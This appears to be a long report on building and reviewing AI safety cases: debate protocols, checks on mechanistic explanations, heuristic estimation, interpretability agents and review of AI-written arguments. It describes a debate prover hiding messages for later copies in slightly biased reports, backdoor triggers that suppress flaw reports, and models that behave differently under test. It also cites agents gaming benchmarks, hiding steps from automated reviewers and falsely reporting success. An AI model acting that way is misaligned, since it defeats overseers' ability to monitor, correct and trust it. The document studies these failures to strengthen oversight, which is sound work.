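In each round of that protocol, the prover reports the probability that the next step of a computation will be 1. If the opponent objects, the verifier estimates the probability from samples and rules against the prover if the report is too far off. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because sampling is inexact. For a computation that isn't very sensitive to errors, the tolerance is about 1/600.

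The prover can use this tolerance to send a message. For example, a coin could come up heads 50.1% of the time if the secret is "yes" and 49.9% if it is "no". Ten tosses reveal practically nothing. After a million tosses, the expected numbers of heads differ by 2,000, which is four times the usual random variation, so anyone who knows the code can read the secret with fair confidence. In the debate, the information grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the bias in each report. Within some range, the bias is large enough to reveal a substantial amount and small enough for the prover to keep winning.

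This is consistent with the debate theorem, which is about whether the verdict is correct, but it is a problem for a safety case that also needs the transcript to be harmless. An agent could use its debates to leave information for a later copy that has access to the logs, even though the developers reset the datacentre between runs. The result covers one protocol and an artificial kind of secret, and it is about what a transcript contains, whether or not any reader notices. But a debater that can choose among many true arguments has similar freedom to influence what human readers believe about other matters.

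Holland and colleagues propose an extra check that looks for small deviations in the same direction over many rounds. The check narrows the range of biases that a prover can introduce undetected, but it requires more work from the verifier, and they do not claim that it keeps transcripts free of hidden information in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hiding information in sub-claims among the problems that prover-estimator debate leaves open.

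## Checking AI-written explanations of how a model works

In debate, developers infer what training has produced from a model's rewards and answers. A mechanistic explanation would give them more direct evidence by describing which internal computations produce a given behaviour. For example, two models might report every security flaw in every test, one because it looks for flaws and the other because it has recognised that it is being tested. Mechanistic explanations of the two models should differ even though their test results are the same.

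Most of the work on checking explanations uses small networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut down to a single attention head. An attention head decides how much weight to give each item in the input and passes on information from the items it favours. The explanation of this network makes three claims:

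- The head gives more weight to larger numbers. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4.
- The head copies the number it attends to into the output.
- Nothing else matters much, including the order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head.

If the input is 12, 40, 7, 3, nearly all the weight goes to 40 and the head copies it. Any of the claims could be false. The weights could depend on the order, the head could copy some numbers badly, or the direct path could contribute to the output. The last claim is the hardest to check because it covers everything the explanation leaves out. A safety case also depends on it most, since a dishonest model's computations could be in a part that nobody described.

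### Changing the parts

The most common check is to change parts of the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Replacing parts that don't matter, according to the explanation, should leave the behaviour unchanged. The result is a measure of how much of the original behaviour survives. The tester needs the explanation, access to the network's internals and a set of example inputs.

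The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the tester removes a part or sets its output to zero. Gross and colleagues ablated the component that lets the order of the numbers affect the head's weights. Across 151 trained networks, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which supports the claim that the order doesn't matter.

Setting a part to zero can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, uses realistic replacements instead:

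1. The researcher writes down which features of the input each part is supposed to depend on.
2. For each part, a program picks another input at random that shares those features, and substitutes the part's activity on that input.
3. The program does this throughout the network for many inputs and compares the network's performance with the original.

According to the explanation above, the weight on 40 doesn't depend on which number comes last. So if the program computes the weights as if the last number were 25 instead of 3, the network should still answer 40. A large drop in performance means the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

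A small drop is harder to interpret, because it is an average. Suppose a coding model reports 99% of security flaws, and an explanation claims that a certain part, B, plays no role in this. In fact B suppresses the report whenever the program contains a particular comment, which happens once in 100,000 programs:

| Programs | Share of programs | Flaws reported by the full model | Flaws reported with B replaced |
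|---|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 99.999% | 99% | 99% |
| With the comment | 0.001% | 0% | 99% |
| All | 100% | 98.999% | 99% |

Replacing B changes the average by a thousandth of a percentage point. If a tester tries 10,000 random programs, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the comment. The explanation then passes, and anyone who knows the comment can use it to hide a flaw whenever they like.

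The network that picks the largest number has a harmless version of this problem. The head copies large numbers reliably, but for numbers up to about 6 its strongest output is often a different number. The copying claim is therefore unreliable when all four numbers are that small, as they are in 2,401 of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss all of them about 87% of the time.

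Interventions also mislead when two parts do the same job. If the tester removes either one, the other takes over, and the tester may conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but a large network has far too many combinations of parts to test. Testers can search for inputs on which the explanation fails rather than sample inputs at random, but failing to find any doesn't show that none exist.

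### Proving a bound

Gross and colleagues turned the explanation into a guarantee that covers every input. Their method needs the network's weights, an explanation and an exact definition of good performance. The researchers first prove that a calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. A computer then runs the calculation on one particular network to get an accuracy that the network is certain to reach.

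Researchers use the explanation to choose which calculation to try. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy comes out low, possibly close to zero, but it is still a true lower bound. This makes the method attractive for explanations written by an untrusted AI system.

Brute force can measure the network's accuracy without an explanation of how the network works. With four input numbers and 64 possible values for each, a computer can run the network on all 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct answers. A fifth number would multiply the work by more than 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10²⁰ possible prompts of just four tokens.

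The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. For the input 12, 40, 7, 3, the proof uses simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 3 and 7, 40, 7, 3. If the network outputs 40 on all of these, it must also output 40 on the original, because a mixture of 12 and 7 can't push it toward a wrong output more than the worse of the two does. The computation now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, hence the name "cubic proof".

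Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they lump together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the network meets the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. A few of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
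| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder approximations of the weights and the direct path | 28.3% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly in proofs that use even fewer operations, although the networks are no less accurate.

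Much of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of a network each add either 0 or 10 points to the right answer's lead. If the last number is odd, the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0. If it is even, they swap. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's worst case separately can guarantee only 0, because the first part's worst case requires an even number and the second's requires an odd one. Gross and colleagues avoided some of these losses by moving the shared dependence into one part before taking the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof in the table would guarantee only 34.9%.

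The bound also gives some evidence of the explanation's quality. For proofs of the same type, it tended to be higher when a network's weights more closely followed the simple pattern in the explanation, though the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations.

Small errors are a bigger obstacle. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and the differences look like noise. If a hundred such errors each shift a result by up to 1 in either direction, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of 10 or less. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless somebody can show why the errors cancel. Errors also multiply from one layer of a network to the next. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each weight matrix in a one-layer network, the worst-case error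 was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

Later work has applied the method to networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and on more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these studies obtained useful bounds, and that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. It identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models, and explores building the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's activity as a set of simpler features.

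AI systems could take over much of the writing, but that wouldn't reduce the computation required or make the errors smaller. Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, considers the 2024 study roughly a negative result. It saved only a modest amount of computation even for a toy network on a toy problem, and Dougherty expects similar proofs about the largest transformers to require too much. On this view, formal methods are better used on the software around a model than on the model itself. The evidence so far supports this view for whole language models, although a proof about one small component might still be practical.

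### Arguments weaker than proof

A proof has to rule out every coincidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on alignment, wants a formal standard that demands less. It starts from the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use as a default. If you know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, you multiply them to estimate the chance of both:

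P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

You then revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection.

The main example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near one million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If we treat x and x + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 191. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known connections partly offset this. Accounting for all these connections raises the estimate to about 1 in 145.

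The same method can also fail completely. It again gives 1 in 191 for x and x + 1 both being prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Nothing in the first estimate shows that it leaves this fact out.

Christiano and colleagues call a program that reasons in this way a heuristic estimator. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof, it gives a best guess from whatever arguments people have supplied. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse. An AI system that chose which arguments to supply might therefore be able to skew the estimate using only valid arguments.

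The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such estimates for failures that are too rare to find by testing. *Competing with sampling*, its 2025 description of the programme, gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million outputs, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

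The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger could make all three hold together, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Three million separate tests of the conditions would not reveal such a trigger, so the explanation of the model's structure has to show whether one exists.

In 2025 ARC turned its hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation no larger than about the size of the network, does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. The idea is that its estimates never depend on assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough explanation predicts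 that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Random sampling would now give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its figure for those hundred inputs only, and stays near 0 until it is given an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This protects against a model that behaves well whenever somebody is testing it.

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights without running them on any input. In these simple networks, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages, spreads and correlations of the units' activity.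 It can also track more complicated correlations, but this takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and sufficiently high precision, sampling takes longer than their algorithm by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions (the rule by which each unit transforms its input), but the experiments used a more common kind. With four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of rare outputs to within 30%, even when they were a hundred times too rare for sampling with similar resources to detect. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had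 not optimised it for the hardware.

The algorithm can't yet handle the structure that training creates, which is what a safety case needs to know about. In a random network, complicated correlations are small and the algorithm can ignore most of them. In a trained network, some may be essential, and an explanation would have to show the estimator which ones. An Alignment Research Center researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. In earlier experiments on trained language models, described in the center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity beat plain random sampling but did worse than a form of sampling that looks for the rare outputs.

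In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's returning executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but he puts the chance that finding them will be practical at less than 50%. Nobody writing a safety case today can use a heuristic argument of this kind for a trained language model.

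### Explanations written by AI agents

Intervention is the only one of these methods that researchers already use on trained language models, and AI agents can now carry it out. An agent proposes what a part of the model does, writes code for an experiment, reads the result and revises its proposal.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such agents are right, using networks whose workings the researchers already knew. The networks come from short programs for jobs such as counting or sorting, and their training keeps each step of the program in a known part. The agents had to explain 163 parts across 84 circuits, where a circuit is the set of parts that do the job. They had to assign each part to one of five categories, describe it, and work out what the whole circuit was for.

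| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common category would get 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models were far from reliable on circuits that averaged two parts. Gemini identified the task more often than it explained the parts well. The agents also saw examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes guess what a circuit did without understanding how it worked. Stronger models released since then may do better.

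The stronger models' first guesses usually fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed or never settled on a hypothesis. In a safety case, such failures would leave plausible explanations supported by weak evidence. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partially.

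For ordinary language models, there is usually no known correct explanation to check against, so researchers compare an agent's explanation with one that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six well-studied circuits, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent's explanations often agreed with the experts', but the agreement turned out to be weak evidence.

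When asked about one of the circuits without being able to run experiments, Claude listed the parts and their functions from memory. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the circuit, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original publication. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. An agent could therefore produce the right explanation first and then run experiments that had no influence on it.

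Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used the experimental results or relied on memory by scrambling the results before the agent saw them. With heavy scrambling its explanations became much worse, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With milder scrambling they hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent could still interpret the results despite the noise or that it relied on memory. They also gave the same model a fixed batch of results and a single attempt, with no chance to design experiments, and it did about as well as the agent.

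The experts' explanations had errors too. One publication described an attention head as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that described the head accurately.

They therefore proposed a test that doesn't need an expert answer. If an explanation puts two attention heads in the same group because they do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test scores a grouping from −1 to 1, and a positive score means heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. For the circuit that Claude had memorised, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. For the largest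 circuit, with 64 heads, the agent's groupings averaged −0.13 and the experts' scored 0.17.

The agent's groupings were better than chance but much less coherent than the experts', a difference that agreement scores can fail to show. However, swapping heads tests only how they are grouped, because two heads may be interchangeable even if the explanation of what they both do is wrong.

Other studies are more favourable to agents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent propose competing explanations of single features and test them with targeted prompts, which gave better explanations than a single attempt. Haklay and colleagues' result may differ because explaining how dozens of heads work together is harder than explaining one feature.

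*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system with a separate agent for verification. The agents work in isolated contexts and pass each other written records, which makes it harder for one agent's reasoning to influence another's. But Claude Opus 4.7 played every role in all four case studies, so one misunderstanding could affect both the explanation and its verification.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, reports that current mechanistic tools, which look inside a model, give interpretability agents no clear gains over studying behaviour alone. An agent that only studies behaviour can still make useful predictions, but a model that can game an ordinary test can mislead it in the same way.

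### Explanations too large to read

The explanation of the network that picks the largest number takes a person a minute to read. ARC expects a full explanation of a large model to be as big as the model itself and just as incomprehensible. Instead of a person reading it, an algorithm would take it as input and estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic output.

When an explanation is a proof, its size has little effect on whether people can trust it. The guarantee holds even if nobody understands why the calculation worked, just as a kernel can check a 13-million-line proof. People need to read only the definition of good performance and the argument that the calculation never overstates it.

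Interventions lose more of their value when nobody has read the explanation. A program can still swap parts according to it, but people can no longer notice that a claim is odd or that the explanation omits a suspicious part. They have only the average score, which hid the rare comment in the coding model.

A heuristic estimate lacks the guarantee a proof gives, so a false explanation could produce a false estimate. An explanation could also just state the answer without explaining how the network produces it. ARC addresses this by having the estimator answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, since a short explanation can't contain all the answers. This works against explanations that only state answers, but one written to mislead could be accurate on nearly every question and wrong about the single trigger that matters, which random questions would probably miss.

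In ARC's preferred version, a trusted algorithm builds the explanation while monitoring the network's training, and the estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. A mathematical guarantee covers the accuracy of the result on average. This approach is reasonable if the guarantee can be proved and people control the algorithm, but it doesn't work for an explanation that an untrusted AI system provides afterwards. ARC also considers a stricter version in which the estimator has enough time to check the explanation, but this would multiply the computing time by the number of weights.

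A record of how training built up a network's structure might also reveal how the network works when no practical analysis of the finished network could. This would matter if someone scrambled the weights so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from them than from running the network. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled in this way. A developer who wants to keep this option has to collect the record during training, before there is any explanation to check.

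Developers can also test the whole process on models with deliberately planted bad behaviour. One team trains several models, gives some of them a rare trigger for bad behaviour, and keeps the details to itself. The AI system then explains all the models, and the team compares the estimated rates of bad behaviour with the rates it built in. If the estimates miss the planted triggers, the developers know not to rely on the method. Successful detection is evidence for the method, but only for triggers that people could think of and knew how to plant.

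## Reviewing theory that cannot be formalised

Suppose an AI system supplies the definition of deception for the coding model's safety case, along with ten pages arguing that it is the right one. By this definition, a model deceives someone if it states something it believes to be false. Before a release, a reviewer asks the coding model about security flaws in its work. The model accurately describes ten minor flaws and leaves out a serious one. Everything it said was true, so it did not deceive the reviewer under this definition. A broader definition would count anything a model says or leaves out to give someone a false belief. This would cover the omission, but also a bluff in poker.

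Lean can check what follows from a definition, and researchers can measure how often a model's behaviour meets it. Neither method can establish which definition the safety case should use. Researchers have to settle that by argument, and if an AI system wrote the argument, people have to judge it without a proof checker or an experiment.

### Carlsmith's distinction

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this kind of theory conceptual research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, they can use experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research they have neither when they must decide, and can only rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political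 debate.

Whether work counts as conceptual research in this sense depends on how it can be checked, not on how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count, because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Carlsmith worries about conceptual research because people have a poor record of evaluating it. Physicists and biologists agree on a great deal, while disagreements in philosophy tend to persist. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, but he counts definitions of agency, threat models and overall strategies as conceptual. Every safety case is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

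He proposes that developers automate experimental alignment research first, because they can check it, and then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. The experiments might include these:

- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reach the same results with the model's help.
- Researchers write philosophical arguments with deliberate mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and test whether AI assistance helps them.
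- A model forecasts events that happened after its training data ends.
- Developers train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade. The result helps them predict how the model will do on problems that nobody can grade.

The last experiment gives evidence about the author rather than the argument. People already use both kinds of evidence together, as when a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing one. If the suspect were a very capable AI system, the detective would lose that reason.

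### Objections to the plan

In the discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that a reviewer can usually verify an AI system's claim that an analysis has left something out, but has no way to verify a claim that nothing is missing. For example, once somebody mentions the omitted flaw, anyone can see that the narrow definition of deception misses it, but nobody can confirm that the broader definition misses nothing. Carlsmith replied that developers face the same problem when they ask a model for better network designs, since they can test only what it suggests. This is a fair answer to the claim that alignment is harder than other fields, but it doesn't help a safety case much. Overlooking a better design makes a network somewhat less efficient, while overlooking a form of deception can make the safety case's main claim false.

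Another reader doubted the step from easier to harder problems. A model might have learned to produce arguments that only look good to people. On easy problems these are nearly the same as good arguments, so the model would pass, but its arguments would fail on the hard problems where nobody can spot the failure. This could happen without any intent to deceive. The experiment is therefore informative only if it includes problems that fool people who don't already know the answer.

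A third objection was that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The reader explained the difference by saying that one team had instead measured how long the chemicals take to clear the gap between cells. Carlsmith answered that scientists can test this explanation once they have it. That is true, but somebody has to think of it first, and an alignment experiment can likewise give a repeatable result while measuring the wrong thing.

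Carlsmith also took comfort from commercial incentives, because companies need to evaluate AI work in many other fields. But companies can often wait and judge that work by its results. Faulty code eventually fails, and a bad head of marketing eventually loses customers. A company could therefore automate a lot of its business without learning to judge an argument before acting on it. Carlsmith's essay acknowledges that a developer who relies on a flawed safety case may not get a second try.

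### Automation collapse

Developers might hope to avoid AI-written arguments altogether by letting AI systems invent safety methods and letting experiments decide which ones to keep. An argument from 2024 that goes by the name of automation collapse holds that this saves less human reasoning than it seems to. It compares three levels of automation:

1. People write the safety method and argue that it works.
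2. An AI system writes the method, and people accept it if it passes experiments that they designed.
3. An AI system writes the method and the reasoning behind it, perhaps with new kinds of experiment, and people check the reasoning.

The argument leaves aside systems that people trust to know when they are right.

Even when experiments alone are used to choose a method, people still specify which methods the AI system may try, how to score them and when to stop. This procedure is a human-written safety method that contains an automated search, so the second level reduces to the first. The procedure is safe only if methods that pass the experiments are safe, and people have to argue for that themselves.

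For example, the experiments might use honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. A search through hundreds of training methods might find one that only teaches the model to recognise honeypots. The developers need to explain why this won't happen, or why they would notice if it did. That explanation is a theoretical premise, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the explanation for a method that people wrote by hand.

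Automation can still be useful despite the collapse, since the search may be much faster than people. But if the developers understand why their experiments are sufficient, they may be able to use that understanding in a simpler procedure. For instance, they could train one model to rewrite conversations until another misbehaves, instead of using an AI researcher that designs its own tests.

Having people check the AI system's reasoning avoids the collapse but requires conceptual review. Even evidence of danger can be hard to judge. Suppose an AI researcher tries many rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a mostly well-behaved model misbehave. Reviewers must then decide whether anyone would ever send that request. Under the 2024 argument, developers should decide before the work starts who will review such reasoning and by what standard of evidence.

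### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) relied on experiments to decide almost everything. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor and a score on public benchmarks. The researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

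For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, and on three of the failures no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The study shows that agents can find useful training methods quickly when people already know how to measure the problem.

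The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, and some did more than one of these. None of the excluded methods was reported as the best for a failure. The 2.4% includes only cheating that an automated monitor flagged and that Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, confirmed.

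In this study, deception meant stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. That is essentially the narrow definition from the coding example. A training method could score perfectly by this definition and leave the model as willing as before to omit a serious flaw. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark, and not a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked. The later wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is an improvement because fallible people specified them.

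### The argument that errors will go unnoticed

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of a warning from the UK AI Security Institute in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that AI-written alignment research could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

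They begin with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. They think alignment research contains many of the dangerous kind, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. As evidence that such tasks exist, they cite nineteenth-century physics. Most physicists then believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity forced them to give it up. Scientists usually correct their mistakes in this way, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

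Experts have sometimes agreed with each other and been wrong. It is reasonable to infer that this can also happen with judgements about alignment, though nobody has measured how often alignment researchers get them wrong. Researchers can correct some errors by testing their ideas on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that the results will hold for systems more capable than people.

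Suppose a model is being trained on human approval. It writes 100 arguments, of which 80 are sound, 10 contain an obvious mistake and 10 contain a mistake that reviewers miss. The reviewers approve 90, and training makes the model write more like those 90. The obvious mistakes disappear, while arguments with hidden mistakes earn as much reward as sound ones. The model now makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers catch none of them. If a hidden mistake also makes an argument more persuasive, for instance by removing an awkward exception, training can make such mistakes more common.

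This step follows if reviewers have consistent blind spots and training rewards their approval. The size of the effect is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues cite impossible coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will fake success when they can't achieve it, but not that faking is becoming harder to detect, since the developers detected it. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

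They also expect AI systems to make unfamiliar mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A person would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. In mathematics, the evidence so far points towards familiar mistakes. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, reports that the mathematicians who wrote its questions found mostly logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications. But they could record only the errors they recognised, so the result can't rule out unfamiliar ones.

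Finally, a solution for very advanced systems might use concepts that people cannot follow, so they could not find its errors. This is conjecture, and such a solution would be dangerous only if the developer accepted the argument anyway. Reviewers can refuse to rely on an argument they don't understand, though a company may find that difficult if the argument is the last thing it needs for a release.

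The volume of AI-written work makes each of these problems worse. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. Reviewers of human work rely on cues such as the quality of the writing and the handling of unusual cases. These cues would be the same across papers from one AI source, so readers would have to be equally suspicious of all 100. According to the essay, a system that writes ten papers a year with formal proofs would be preferable, but no formal proof is available for a definition of deception.

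### What reviewers of AI-written proofs have missed

Informal proofs provide the best evidence about expert review, because specialists usually end up agreeing on whether a proof is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's model attempted ten research-level problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems they have solved but not published. When OpenAI posted the attempts on 14 February, its chief scientist said six had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

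By 20 February, OpenAI was confident in five of its proofs. It had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Throughout the process, people had suggested retrying promising strategies, asked the model to clarify proofs after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. Outsiders corrected the mistake within a week, but they had a public challenge and official solutions to work with, which reviewers of an argument inside a company's safety case would not have.

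The organisers ran a more careful test in June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems and collected 39 solutions. Thirty specialists reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and every solution had two or three referees. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs.

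The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Training on approval might produce this pattern, because detail impresses a hurried reader. But human authors also write this way, and the organisers did not compare human and AI solutions. The referees also noticed these flaws, which counts against the idea that such flaws are invisible.

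The test was designed to measure the AI systems, and nobody planted errors in the proofs, so we don't know how many errors the referees missed. The referees worked intensively for two days, whereas reviewing a proof typically takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. The magazine also quotes one organiser calling the grading "painful" and "thankless". At two reports each, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need 1,444 reports.

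Other cases show that reviewers miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, an AI checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found a major error in a proof by GPT-6 Pro. The model repaired the proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. These individual cases don't show how often reviewers miss errors, but they are a reason not to count several clean AI reviews as strong evidence.

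AI checkers also raise false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 supposed errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and flagged it for omitting a case that the statement being proved did not require.

Human work is also an imperfect standard. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) screened more than 65,000 mathematics papers by computer and reported error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. These rates depend on the screening program's accuracy, but they suggest that reviewers of AI-written theory should not assume the human papers it builds on are free of errors.

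Economic theory may be a closer comparison for alignment, because much of its substance is in the choice of assumptions. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked AI models about papers with incorrect results. The models were good at following an objection once the economist had pointed to the problem, and ChatGPT Pro could complete a refutation when given the key idea. None concluded on its own that a result was wrong, and Gemini at first endorsed and defended the incorrect proofs. OSVerify's successes later that year suggest that specialised tools can do better, at least in mathematics.

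All these studies are about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce useful definitions and frameworks. If even mathematicians lack such a test, a good record of checking proofs is little evidence of how well anyone can review a definition of deception.

### What structured review can add

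A review team can begin by breaking the ten pages on deception into smaller claims:

- The definition gives the right answer in every case on a list that people wrote beforehand.
- The experiments in the safety case measure deception in the same sense.
- The sources that the argument cites support what it takes from them.
- No important form of deception falls outside the definition.

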